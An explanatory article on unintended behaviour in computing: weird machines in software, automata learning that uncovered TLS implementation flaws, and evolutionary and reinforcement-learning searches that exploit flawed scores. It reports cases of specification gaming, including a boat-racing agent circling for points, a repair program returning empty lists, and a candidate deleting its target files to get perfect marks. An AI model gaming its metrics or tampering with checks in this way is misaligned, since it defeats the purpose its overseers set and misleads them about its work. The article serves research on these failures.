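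The same reasoning covers any grid of fixed size, since it has only finitely many arrangements. Etse notes that whether the ant ever reaches a given cell becomes decidable once the ant is restricted to a finite area. But a decidable question can still be impractical to answer. A ten-by-ten Life board has 2<sup>100</sup> arrangements, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and the number of joint states multiplies in the same way when separate automata interact.

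### States that the design does not contain

Real computers have finite memory, so a real program is also a finite automaton, though usually an enormous one. Dullien used this fact in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) to define what it means for software to go wrong. The developer has a finite-state machine in mind, often without writing it down, which Dullien calls the intended machine. The processor is a general-purpose machine, and the program's job is to make it imitate the intended machine.

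The processor's states then fall into three groups. Some represent a state of the intended machine. Others are brief steps between such states, as when a program has stored half of a record and is about to store the other half. Dullien calls the remaining states weird states, because they have no meaning in the intended machine. A processor can enter a weird state through a programming mistake, which Dullien thinks is probably the most common cause, through a hardware fault that changes a bit in memory, or through damage to the stored program.

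After a program enters a weird state, the processor keeps executing the same instructions, although their author wrote them for states of the intended machine. Suppose, for example, that the walling robot's program stores Moving as 00, Walling as 01 and Avoiding as 10. The fourth two-bit value, 11, is not in the robot's table. The program checks the second bit first and, if it is 1, keeps the motors off and waits for the timer to run out.

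Now a fault turns 10 into 11 while the robot is avoiding the other type. The robot stops, but the timer doesn't start, because the program starts it only when the robot enters Walling in the ordinary way. The robot may stand still until a moving robot of its own type passes and restarts the timer. When the timer runs out, the program writes 10, which returns the robot to a state in the table. Every instruction worked as written, but no one could have predicted the long stop from reading the table.

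A weird machine, in Dullien's definition, is the computing device that arises when a program's ordinary transitions act on weird states. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a 2009 conference talk. Whoever sends the program its inputs controls a machine that nobody designed. Its states are hard to list, and nobody knows in advance how much it can compute. Unintended states and long-run surprises can therefore occur together, because the effects of the program's transitions on weird states may be as hard to foresee as the effects of the rules in Life.

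Many weird states do no serious harm. To separate a dangerous fault from a mere malfunction, Dullien requires the designer to state security properties, which are statements that must hold for the intended machine. The paper's example is a small server that stores a secret under a password and hands it over to anyone who supplies that password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so somebody who sends k messages should obtain another user's secret with a probability of at most

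k / 2<sup>32</sup>

which is about 1 in 4,300 for a million messages. A fault that makes the server print the wrong error code leaves this property intact. A fault that improves the odds violates it.

Dullien wrote two programs for the same intended machine and considered an attacker who can change a single bit of the stored data. One program keeps its records in a plain list of fixed slots, and Dullien proved that the change gives the attacker no significant advantage there. The other links its records together to find them faster, and the same attacker can break its security property. Because both programs implement the same intended machine, studying the design alone could not have revealed this difference. Dullien recommends safeguards that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program quickly. For the robot, such a safeguard would check for the value 11.

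### Recovering the machine by querying it

A tester who cannot read a program's code can still work out much of the state machine it implements. Automata learning sends the program sequences of messages and builds a machine that gives the same replies. The tester supplies a list of messages and a way to reset the program.

An invented server accepts two messages, "log in" and "read". Its specification has two states, before and after login, and the server must refuse to read out data in the first. The learner begins by trying short sequences of messages, resetting the server before each one. After a reset, the server refuses "read". After "log in", it answers "read" with data, so it must be in a different state. After one refused "read", it replies to both messages as it did at the start, so the learner provisionally treats this as the starting state. The learner's first hypothesis has two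 states and matches the specification.

The learner then tests the hypothesis on longer sequences. It sends "read" three times and expects three refusals, but the third reply contains data. This counterexample forces it to split the starting state, and after more queries it arrives at the machine that the server really implements:

| State | After "log in" | After "read" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Accepts; goes to Logged in | Refuses; goes to One refusal |
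| One refusal | Accepts; goes to Logged in | Refuses; goes to Logged in |
| Logged in | Accepts; stays in Logged in | Sends data; stays in Logged in |

The specification has no state called "One refusal". The table shows that, through this state, two refused requests have the same effect as logging in. An ordinary test would miss this because it would log in before reading, and so it would pass.

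The weak point is the decision to stop testing. Because the tester does not know the true machine, no finite set of tests can confirm a hypothesis unless the tester assumes something about the machine's size. The W-method, a common procedure, is certain to find any difference if the true machine has no more than a chosen number of extra states beyond those in the hypothesis. Allowing for one extra state is enough for the server above. If the server let people in after a hundred refusals instead of two, its machine would have 101 states, and a tester who allowed for only a few extra states would accept the two-state hypothesis.

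The best-known use of the method is on TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. In a TLS handshake, the two sides exchange messages in a fixed order to agree on keys before they send data. In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, de Ruiter and Poll (2015) learned the state machines of nine implementations and found new security flaws in three: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the TLS library that comes with Java. The servers' state machines had between 6 and 16 states, and learning one, with an allowance of two extra states, took between 6 minutes and a little over 8 hours. No two implementations had the same state machine, although all followed the same standard.

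The flaws showed up as extra states or extra routes. In GnuTLS 3.3.8, a message meant to keep a connection alive led into a second copy of the normal handshake and erased the record that the two sides use to check that nobody has altered their earlier messages. After the developers fixed the fault, the machine learned from a later version had 7 states instead of 12. The Java machine had a second route to exchanging data, on which the server accepted unencrypted data from the client. Oracle, which maintains Java, fixed this in January 2015.

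An extra state is a reason to look more closely, but a person has to judge whether it is harmful. The mbed TLS library had several odd ways to reach the point of exchanging data, but none seemed exploitable. Conversely, nqsb-TLS had only 8 states but sent its error alerts unencrypted. De Ruiter and Poll think developers of security protocols should remove any superfluous behaviour, whether or not anyone can show that it is harmful. Implementations are harder to compare with the TLS standard because it describes the protocol in prose and leaves much of the error handling open. In a parallel study, *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues first wrote a reference machine by hand and then tested implementations against it. This makes departures easier to recognise, but somebody has to get the reference right, and TLS has many modes, each with a different order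 of messages.

Learning also misses any behaviour that its messages don't trigger. It would not have found Heartbleed, a notorious 2014 flaw in how OpenSSL handled one kind of message, because the learner varies the order of messages but not their detailed contents. Nor would it find a deliberate back door that opens when somebody sends the same message a hundred times.

Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, moved the method from the laboratory to live servers. They tried it at 7,337 domains and obtained 1,304 state machines, using up to 60 message types, compared with at most 12 in the 2015 study. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of message types and roughly with the square of the number of states, so they stored earlier replies and reused them. These answered 99.79% of the learner's queries on average.

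There were too many machines to inspect by eye, so Maehren and colleagues gave their program a list of correct message sequences. It flagged every transition that left those sequences without ending the session, and every transition that later rejoined them. They found 11 domains where an attacker could bypass the check for altered handshake messages, a protection that had also failed in GnuTLS ten years earlier. They reported a flaw of this kind in Citrix NetScaler, a commercial product. Two further domains gave replies that could help an attacker decrypt traffic. These counts cannot be generalised to the whole Internet, because most domains yielded no machine and the list of domains came from companies that invite security research.

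Live servers also reply inconsistently, for example when a reply arrives late or two computers with different software share one address. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, the program repeated the query seven times and kept the most common answer. The learner could not have finished without some such rule, but the vote also discards evidence of real faults that occur only occasionally. Maehren and colleagues treat every learned machine as a hypothesis and send the server more queries to check the flaws it suggests.

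*Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) extends the method from TLS to SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (2026) deals with automata that can also store and compare data values. An ordinary finite automaton needs a separate state for every value it has to remember, so it may need an enormous number of states to model a program that checks whether a number matches one it received earlier.

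## Evolutionary search that meets the score and misses the purpose

Evolutionary search can find unintended states when nobody is looking for them, whereas automata learning finds them because a tester is looking. Selection favours any candidate that scores well, even one that does so by triggering a flaw in the score, the simulator or the test. A result that scores well this way without serving the intended purpose is called an exploit.

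### Why selection finds loopholes

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw and outscores every honest candidate. If the candidates are independent, the chance of meeting at least one exploit among n of them is

1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

This comes to 9.5% after 100 candidates, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. An engineer who tries a hundred designs by hand will probably miss the flaw, but a modest evolutionary run will almost certainly hit it. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, bred populations of several hundred simulated animals made of blocks. Runs typically lasted 50 to 100 generations, so a single run could test more than 10,000 creatures.

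Selection then multiplies the exploit. If a population of 100 has 99 legitimate candidates that score 10 and one exploit that scores 100, the average is 10.9, so under the roulette-wheel rule the exploit should fill about nine of the next 100 parent slots. If offspring are plain copies, exploits make up about 9 of the 100 candidates in the next generation, 50 in the second and 91 in the third. A human designer who found the same trick would usually recognise it as a mistake and discard it, but the program selects on score alone.

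Real candidates descend from one another, so they are not independent. This makes some exploits harder to find and others easier. If a flaw raises the score only when ten details are exactly right, and getting nine right gives no benefit, the search may never reach it. If a partial exploit already scores slightly better than an attempt at the intended task, selection leads the population toward the full exploit. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the intended solution. For example, a creature can fall over without coordinating its joints, so a random creature is far more likely to fall than to walk.

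The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give its usual form as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among creatures that nobody has selected for speed, a fast one may well be a good walker. But selection for speed favours any creature that is fast for any reason, so it finds the ones that are fast without walking well. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) gives a human example, in which French colonial officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails to exterminate rats, and residents began farming rats.

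Scoring the true goal directly would avoid the problem, but this is often impractical. Dharna and colleagues explain that the goal may be too hard to specify, or success may be too rare at first to guide the search. If walking scores one and everything else scores zero, every member of a random population with no walkers gets the same score. The engineer therefore scores something easier to measure that usually accompanies walking.

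### What the collected cases can show

Most of the known examples come from one collection. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the mailing lists of their field, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they sorted into four categories:

- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score asks for something other than what the experimenter meant.
- **Unintended debugging:** the search exploits an unknown bug in software or hardware.
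- **Exceeded expectations:** the search finds a valid solution that the experimenter had not thought of or had thought impossible.
- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembles something in nature.

The exploits below come mainly from the first two categories.

The 32 cases are a "greatest hits" selection, so they show what can happen but not how often. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between what experimenters mean to select and what they actually select. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* describes the problem as familiar to most practitioners. Both statements rest on experience, and Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to measure how often surprises happen. The published literature cannot supply the figure either, because researchers usually report only the final, successful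 experiment.

### The score leaves something out

Sims wanted creatures that could move over land, and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the first runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving. When a rigid pole topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's height, so taller creatures scored higher without taking a step. The trick is easy to see in the animations, and Sims links to a reel of outtakes with similar "unexpected methods of cheating".

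Sims kept the speed score but changed the start of the test. The program first simulated each creature without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and then began to reward movement. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed scores, which need a new reward, from flawed environments, which need a new simulation, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. The falling towers are an example, since changing either the reward or the simulation could have prevented them.

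Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes a tall tower that stood still. He therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times as high as before.

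These numbers looked like a breakthrough until Krcah watched the creatures. Each had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot, which had started as the lowest block, high into the air. The repair had removed an earlier exploit but allowed this one. Sims had scored jumping by the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment. The falling pole would gain little on that measure, because its head is near the ground while its foot is in the air.

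Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolutionary search on a lens design problem. An earlier study, using another optimisation method, had identified two families of solutions as probably the best. The evolved design outperformed them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The problem is obvious from the dimensions, and a limit on thickness would have excluded the design. The specification had no such limit, presumably because a human lens designer would not need one.

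Marc Schoenauer's team met a harder version of the same omission in geophysics. They wanted to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored candidate layouts by a standard criterion based on how the waves align. The experimenters were delighted when the search produced layouts with very high scores. Then an expert saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept.

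One number would be enough to fix the lens specification, but not to describe plausible geology. The expert could reject the layouts at sight by using knowledge that the fitness function lacked, and someone would have to turn that knowledge into rules before the search could use it. Lehman and colleagues see some value in such failures because they can make experts state what they had taken for granted.

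A flaw in the score remains when the search method changes. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned a boat-racing game through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single player by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

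### The test has a gap

Many fitness functions are collections of tests. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs through evolution, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

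Programmers write such tests for other programmers, who would not think of submitting an empty list. If the input is 3, 1, 2 and the test also requires three numbers in the output, the empty list fails, but 1, 1, 1 still passes. The test has to check that the output is in the right order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

In another experiment with evolved repairs, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the scoring program gave full marks whenever it found no file to compare with. Every other candidate then got a perfect score, so selection could no longer favour good programs over bad ones.

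The candidate removed a file that the measure depended on, so measuring the difference between output and target more carefully would not have prevented this. The experimenter has to keep the files where candidates cannot change them, or treat a missing file as a failure.

A third project limited each candidate's processor time so that no program could tie up the computer. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which use almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would catch them. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these projects the researchers eventually obtained working repairs after changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

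The order of the test questions can also leave a gap. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how neural networks can learn something new without losing what they have already learned. Their simulated animals met objects several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The experimenters changed which objects were edible in every generation, so each animal had to learn the answer during its life instead of inheriting it.

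High-scoring networks appeared that had almost no connections and ignored most of what the animal sensed. It was as if a blind person could pick out poisonous mushrooms by colour. When the researchers analysed the networks, they found that food and poison had always alternated. A network could therefore do the opposite of what it had done last time and never look at the object. The repair was to shuffle the order. If food and poison are then equally likely at each step, the alternating rule is right only half the time. (Digital organisms in another of the collected experiments evolved to behave differently during the test itself, which is harder to repair.)

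The length of a test also matters. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell evolved real electronic circuits on a board of programmable switches. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits usually need to keep time. The fitness function rewarded any output signal, closeness to the target frequency, and steadiness over a two-millisecond sample, about 50 cycles of the intended wave.

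One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own wave. Those signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond sample to score well. A longer sample would probably have excluded this circuit, but one that picked up a steadier broadcast could still have passed. The experimenter has to test a circuit away from other signal sources to find out whether it generates its own.

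### The simulated world has a bug

A simulator can contain errors that ordinary designs never expose. In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve the software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. The software must stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

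Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt checked the evolutionary program, found no bug, and turned to the simulator. Some controllers created a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. A 16-bit number, for instance, can hold values from 0 to 65,535, so 65,536 becomes 0. The simulator then recorded a violent stop as one that put no force on the pilot. A check for numbers outside the valid range would remove this exploit.

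Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes called cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated the longest time step it could use, which was longer for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which vibrated and drifted rapidly across the ground.

The simulator checks for collisions only once per time step. A cell falling at one metre per second moves one millimetre in a thousandth of a second, but five centimetres in a twentieth. With the longer step, it can be deep inside the ground before the simulator detects the collision. The simulator then pushes it out with a strong upward force, and the robot gains energy that has no physical source. To prevent this, Cheney and colleagues raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the time step was calculated.

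Sims's swimming creatures gained energy from a related error. The simulator at first used the Euler method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, the simplest form of this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps, which nobody would notice. If the part swings ten times as fast, it grows by a factor of 2.7. The creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims patched the simulator, and later creatures swam in physically plausible ways.

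Repairs do not always succeed. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists had never needed the model to cover this case, so they patched the model. The next results violated another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A search will try arrangements that no physicist would, and a model can be badly wrong for these even if it is accurate for all the others.

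The same applies to simulators that a program learns from data. Ha and Schmidhuber, in work that Dharna and colleagues describe, trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom and evolved a controller inside the imitation. In some runs the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form. Those movements have no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such controllers fail there, usually because they reach situations the training data did not cover.

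### A million points in Q*bert

The best-documented exploit in a game comes from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which examined whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with newer ways of learning to play Atari games. Each generation tested 798 variants of a neural network that received the screen image and chose the joystick movements. Fitness was the game score. If each variant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting a flaw, a generation would have a 55% chance of containing at least one that did.

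In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and is meant to complete one level after another. One evolved network completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level. The previous record for such programs was about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found the behaviour by watching the network play, and could not explain why the game responded as it did. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know of the bug.

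The network did not reliably score a million points. With slightly different starting conditions, it scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs. Its average of 263,242 was not typical of either the runs that triggered the bug or those that missed it. Two other training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that one network played far better than the rest, but its higher average came from the bug.

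A second network stopped advancing through the level and repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. Lehman and colleagues describe this as a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, who ran the experiment, write instead that the player does lose a life but gets enough points from the enemy's death to earn another. If they are right, the game worked as its programmers intended and the only flaw was in the score.

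The million points are a success for someone who wants the highest possible score, but an exploit for someone who uses the score to compare how well different methods learn to play. Researchers who use an old commercial game as a benchmark usually cannot fix its bugs, so they have to watch the play and report the trick along with the score, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did.

### Exploits as a way to find faults

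Some researchers welcome exploits because they expose faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Lehman and colleagues argue that this "unintended debugging" can advance a research programme, and several cases support them. The aircraft brake exploit revealed an overflow, and the vibrating robots revealed a weakness in a simulator, which people could then use with more confidence.

Feldt made this into a method in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), which describes a prototype tool that searches for sequences of tests that bring out new behaviour in a program. In a case study, the tool found faults in both the program and its specification. Feldt also evolved 80 versions of a software controller. They showed little promise as components for fault-tolerant systems, but Feldt proposed using such populations early in a project to see which inputs are difficult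 and which requirements conflict. Lehman and colleagues report that later researchers identified this work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies automatic search to testing and other programming tasks.

In a search for faults, a candidate that breaks the program is what the engineer wants. But a test can score well for being new even if the developer learns nothing useful from it. Feldt's tool therefore uses the developer's feedback to guide the search.

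The debugging argument has two weaknesses as a defence of exploits in ordinary evolutionary design. First, selection favours only faults that raise the score. A bug that makes good designs look bad removes them from the population, and the experimenter may never learn that they existed. Second, somebody has to notice the exploit. Feldt became suspicious because the controllers were nearly perfect almost immediately, and Krcah's creatures scored almost ten times as high as before. An error that made each landing look 3% gentler would have passed for ordinary progress, and the faulty controller could have gone on to the next stage of development.

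## Unexpected solutions that work, and where they stop working

Evolutionary search also produces unexpected solutions that serve the purpose, though at first they can look just like exploits. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which some input signals determine which of the others a program should pass on. The evolved solution seemed to have too few rules to do this, so the experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation. They tested the solution on every possible input, and it was correct each time.

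Lehman and colleagues explain that the solution relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. For example, if a program stops at the first rule that applies, later rules don't need to repeat the conditions that earlier ones have ruled out. The compact solution is correct, but it may fail on software that evaluates the rules in a different order.

Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism's score rose as it covered more of the trail and fell when it stepped off. It could sense whether there was a nutrient beneath it and whether to turn, but not whether the trail had ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. In one run, however, an organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end and got a perfect score.

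The step-counting organism relied on a regularity in the test, as did the neural networks that ignored their food because food and poison always alternated. But the networks were supposed to learn from what they sensed, whereas the organism only had to cover the trail without leaving it. If it also had to handle trails of other lengths, a fixed count would make it stop too early on longer trails and run past the end of shorter ones.

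### Why the robots spun

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the behaviour of small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. In the textbook design, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the robot turns toward the light. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strengths of the connections to see whether it would produce this design.

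The evolved robots reached the light, but often in odd ways. Some backed into it while facing the dark, and others spun toward it in loops. The geometry of a two-wheeled robot helps to explain the loops. If its wheels are a distance w apart and turn at steady speeds, its centre moves in a circle of radius

R = (w / 2) × (v<sub>fast</sub> + v<sub>slow</sub>) / (v<sub>fast</sub> − v<sub>slow</sub>)

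A robot with wheels 10 centimetres apart, running at 10 and 5 centimetres per second, drives in a circle with a radius of 15 centimetres. An almost straight path, with a radius of about 10 metres, requires speeds of 10 and 9.9. Most random settings therefore make the robot spin. A spinning robot can still move toward a light if its path curves less while it heads toward the light than while it heads away, because each loop then ends a little nearer the light.

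Watson and Ficici found that controllers that spin fill an extremely large part of the search space, while those that steer as Braitenberg intended need a delicate balance and fill a tiny part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random controller in 10 spins usefully and one in 10,000 steers as intended. A starting population of 100 would contain about ten spinners but have only about a 1% chance of containing a steerer. Selection can then improve the spinners for many generations before a steerer appears.

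The size of the region explains why the search found spinning, but spinning also had real advantages on these robots. It still worked at high motor speeds, when the textbook design could not correct its heading quickly enough. It was also less likely to get stuck in corners and less affected by hardware differences between robots. The size of the region may partly explain this tolerance, since a slightly weak motor, like a small mutation, would usually leave the robot spinning usefully. But the loops make the journey longer, so the textbook design could still be better where distance or battery life matters.

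### Searching for variety on purpose

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring solutions can settle on the first kind that does well. Novelty search and MAP-Elites are evolutionary methods that deliberately look for different kinds of solutions.

Kenneth Stanley thought of novelty search while using Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images by choosing the parents. Stanley was breeding from a picture of an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. Soon the picture was a car, which Stanley had not set out to make. Novelty search likewise has no target. In its usual form it works as follows:

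1. The experimenter chooses numbers that describe a behaviour, such as the place where a robot finishes.
2. The program runs each candidate and finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. It calculates the candidate's novelty as the average distance to those k behaviours.
4. It adds sufficiently novel candidates to the archive and chooses the most novel as parents.
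5. It copies and varies the parents, then returns to step 2.

Suppose earlier robots finished 2, 3, 4 and 9 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that finishes at 3.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5, while one that finishes at 7 metres has a novelty of 2.5 and is more likely to become a parent.

Novelty search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what earlier robots did, can help in a maze where a dead end lies close to the exit. A score for closeness to the exit favours robots that enter the dead end over those that have just begun the long way round. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end once several have finished there. However, it does not distinguish useful differences from useless ones, so the results depend heavily on how the experimenter describes behaviour.

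MAP-Elites keeps an ordinary score, but compares only candidates of the same kind:

1. The experimenter chooses some features of behaviour and divides each into ranges, which together form a grid.
2. The program tests random candidates and assigns each to the cell that matches its features.
3. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring candidate assigned to it.
4. The program picks an occupied cell, makes a varied copy of its occupant, tests the copy and assigns it by the same rule.
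5. It repeats step 4 until the computing budget runs out.

Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites on a simulated six-legged robot. The grid sorted gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and the score was speed. The team thought it impossible to fill the cell in which no foot touched the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

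The gait qualified partly because the test ignored the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was not yet on its back. It also only had to be faster than other gaits that used no feet, so it could be kept even if ordinary walking was much faster. The variety of gaits was useful when a leg or motor of the real robot broke. The robot used the simulated gaits as a guide, tried some of them, and in under two minutes found one that still worked.

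In another experiment, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The experimenters disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box. MAP-Elites found a fast sweep in which the gripper hit the box hard enough to be forced open, then closed firmly around it. The arm could then carry the box almost as if the gripper worked. This is a good solution for someone who needs the box moved, but it ruins an experiment on what the arm can do without a gripper.

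A workaround can also hide a fault. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated arm that had to reach a point in mid-air. The search took five times as long as before, and when they watched the arm they found that a change to the simulator had disabled its main motor. The arm was slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. The arm still reached the target, so checking only the result would have missed the disabled motor.

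### Thompson's circuit

The hardest case to classify is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a real chip, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits a user can rearrange by loading new settings. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, giving a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's cells, but no clock and no outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task impossible.

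Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, and the program tested every one on the chip itself. It applied five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the total output during each burst. The fitness was

F = |k<sub>1</sub>S<sub>1</sub> − k<sub>2</sub>S<sub>10</sub>| / 10

where S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>10</sub> are the totals for the slow and fast tones. Thompson chose the constants k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub>, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave such useless circuits a positive score, and the search could not get past them.

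Each generation had 50 candidates and each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation gave five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying the input. The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, though rare spikes continued until around generation 4,100.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no connected path through which they could affect the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit work less well. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers meant the cells to work as logic gates, with outputs of 0 or 1. But each gate is a group of transistors with continuously varying voltages, and selection kept any circuit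 that made good use of those voltages.

The circuit worked across the 10 °C range, centred on about 31 °C, that the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties that change with temperature.

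The best circuit also depended on its place on the chip. When Thompson loaded it into a different region, its fitness fell by about 7%. But another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The population could adapt to the new region much faster than it had originally evolved.

An evolved circuit can fail when moved to another chip, even one of the same model. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a pulse generator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three more of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third pulsed at a very different frequency. A simple oscillator they designed by hand varied in frequency by only about 6% across four chips. The evolved generator was already unsteady on its original chip, so it may be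 an unusually fragile example.

Thompson's circuit succeeds at the task that the fitness function measured, and it does the intended job, unlike the sorting program that returned an empty list. It would fail as a product, because a customer needs a circuit that works on every copy of the chip and at any ordinary room temperature. The fitness function did not reward either property, and Thompson wrote of the temperature range that "no more could reasonably be expected of it".

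The circuit uses little silicon and is fragile for the same reason. Thompson points out that human designers make circuits manageable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts affect one another. Evolution did not have to follow these restrictions, so it could use physical effects that a designer would exclude, which is probably why it needed less silicon. But the restrictions also allow an ordinary digital design to work on chips that differ slightly from one another.

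To get robust circuits without giving up this freedom, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later devised the "Evolvatron", an apparatus that exposes circuits to controlled changes in their environment while they evolve. Thompson and Layzell continued this work in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

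A circuit's overall score depends on how the program combines its results from several chips. A circuit that works perfectly on nine chips and fails completely on the tenth scores 90% if the program takes the average, but zero if it takes the worst result. Thompson cautioned that success was not certain, because no experimenter can test every combination of conditions.

### An evolved antenna in space

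NASA tested an evolved design much more thoroughly before relying on it. Its Space Technology 5 mission had three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing about 25 kilograms. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for them in simulation. The requirements were already numerical, with a minimum signal strength in each direction and limits on how much power the antenna could reflect back to the transmitter. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

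The first evolved antenna had four identical arms and met the requirements. While it was in flight-qualification testing, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The satellites now also needed some signal in directions close to the antenna's axis, where the symmetrical design gave none, so the mission could no longer use it.

Linden and colleagues switched to a single bent wire and revised the fitness function. They also excluded branching shapes, which had proved hard to build precisely. The program minimised

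F = reflection score × signal-strength error × unevenness score

The last factor penalised signals that varied around the antenna, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. The team had a new prototype within a month of the change. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in an anechoic chamber that absorbs radio echoes, confirmed that it met the new requirements.

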